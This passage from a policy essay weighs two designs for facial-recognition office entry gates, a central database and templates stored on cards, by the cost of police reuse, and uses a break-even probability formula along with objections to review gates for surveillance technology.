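| Cameras and readers | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Software that can search a list | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Server and connections | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
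| Loading the list and setting up alarms | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$40,000** | **$5,000** |

If the watchlist were worth $30,000 to the police after allowing for running costs and any public dispute, they would add it to the central database but not to the card system. If it were worth $50,000, they would add it to either. Keeping the template on the card therefore prevents only some of the reuse. It would prevent more if the readers could not accept new software, because the police would have to replace them, which would bring the cost back to about $100,000.

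With either design, someone would still have to check false alarms. At the error rate used earlier, there would be about 20 a day if each employee entered twice.

The police might instead have a photo of an unknown protester and want a name. The central database could supply one if the protester worked for the company. The card system has no collection of templates to search, though the photos in the company's personnel files might work almost as well. Both systems may also log who came in and when, as ordinary card gates often do. An employer needs only this log to discipline people for arriving late, so the company should decide how long to keep it whichever design it picks.

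This log also matters for the second question, because police with a power like the one Singapore's police had could obtain both the log and the central database. Whether a court could make the company install new search software is a separate legal question, and the answer may differ between countries. If the supplier runs the server, the reviewer also has to consider who could compel the supplier.

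Staff can't easily do without the gate, since anyone it doesn't let in may lose a day's pay. A staffed desk would help, as long as managers don't treat the people who use it as suspicious. Keeping the old card readers working would also help, and it would make the cameras cheap to remove, because the company could disconnect them without closing the building. If the company had stopped issuing cards, it would first have to buy 2,000 new ones at $5 each, for a total of $10,000.

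The company could agree to review the system again before adding any list other than the current staff list, using the log for pay or discipline, or giving anyone outside the company regular access. A yearly review would catch changes that nobody reported.

### The break-even chance of reuse

Are the gates worth having at all? Let *B* be their benefit over their lifetime, *H* the harm if someone later uses them for coercion, and *p* the chance that this happens. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, and it outweighs the benefit when

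*p > B / H*

Suppose the central database saves three seconds each time someone enters. If 2,000 staff enter twice a day for 220 days, it saves about 733 hours a year. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $22,000 a year, or $110,000 over five years. Both designs also stop people from lending their cards, which is worth $100,000. At the prices in the table, the equipment costs $95,000 for the central database and $60,000 for the card system. Before running costs, the net benefit is $115,000 for the central database and $40,000 for the card system.

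If coercive use would cause 50 people to lose their jobs or spend time in jail without good reason, and we value the harm at $50,000 per person, *H* is $2.5 million. The break-even chance is then 4.6% for the central database and 1.6% for the card system.

The central database saves more time than the card system, which justifies accepting a greater chance of reuse, but it also makes reuse easier and therefore probably more likely. Its extra benefit is $75,000, or 3% of the harm, so it is the better choice only if it raises the chance of reuse by less than three percentage points.

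Only the chance that the gates add should count towards *p*, since the police might have done the same harm with their own cameras.

The calculation depends heavily on *H*, which is hard to estimate. If *H* were $25 million, the central database's break-even chance would fall to 0.46%, and if it were $250,000, it would rise to 46%. Because the company receives most of the benefit while its staff and visitors bear most of the harm, it has a reason to choose a low figure for *H*, and somebody else should check that figure.

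### Objections to such a gate

Almost any system that recognises people could be useful to the police, so a cautious reviewer might block nearly all of them. San Diego's council narrowed its surveillance ordinance partly because the original version required reviews of staff key cards. Reviewers could approve simple systems in groups, on standard conditions such as deleting entry logs after 30 days. The five questions can also lead to a better design instead of a refusal, as when the company puts the templates on cards. Still, each review takes time, and a city with hundreds of systems would have to leave some unreviewed.

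Collingridge's advice has a drawback, because small, reversible systems lack economies of scale. In the turnstile example, choosing the card system means giving up $110,000 worth of saved time. Other losses could be much more serious. A long review of a contact-tracing app during a pandemic could lead to deaths, and a person who has trouble handling a card may need a gate that recognises their face. Reviewers should consider these losses as carefully as the risk of reuse, and work to a deadline.

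A gate can't do much about a state willing to pay for a new surveillance system. It can still limit the existing records such a government can use, because new cameras can't record past visits. But reviewers who answer to that government are unlikely to refuse it anything important. For this reason, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* treats the strength of judicial oversight as the decisive variable. Where courts are weak, not collecting the data is safer than relying on a later review.

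Reviewers may also come to serve the organisations they are supposed to check. Collingridge thought technical experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the narrow needs of the governments and large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted experts to disagree openly and opposing groups to share power, each with a veto. But he didn't explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give weaker groups any influence. At the office, staff representatives could take part in the review, but cleaners from an outside company and visitors might have nobody to speak for them.

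Finally, nobody has a reliable rate of reuse to use for *p*. This matters less when the break-even chance is very high or very low. Most reviewers would approve the system at 60% and would want a very good reason to approve it at 0.01%, but at 4.6% sensible people could disagree. A trial with one gate would show whether it saves three seconds, but it would reveal little about reuse, which can take years to develop. In London, it took 12 years to extend to ordinary crime. The formula can still help to price a safeguard when *p* is unknown. If deleting the entry log every night cuts the chance of reuse by one percentage point, doing so is worth up to $25,000.
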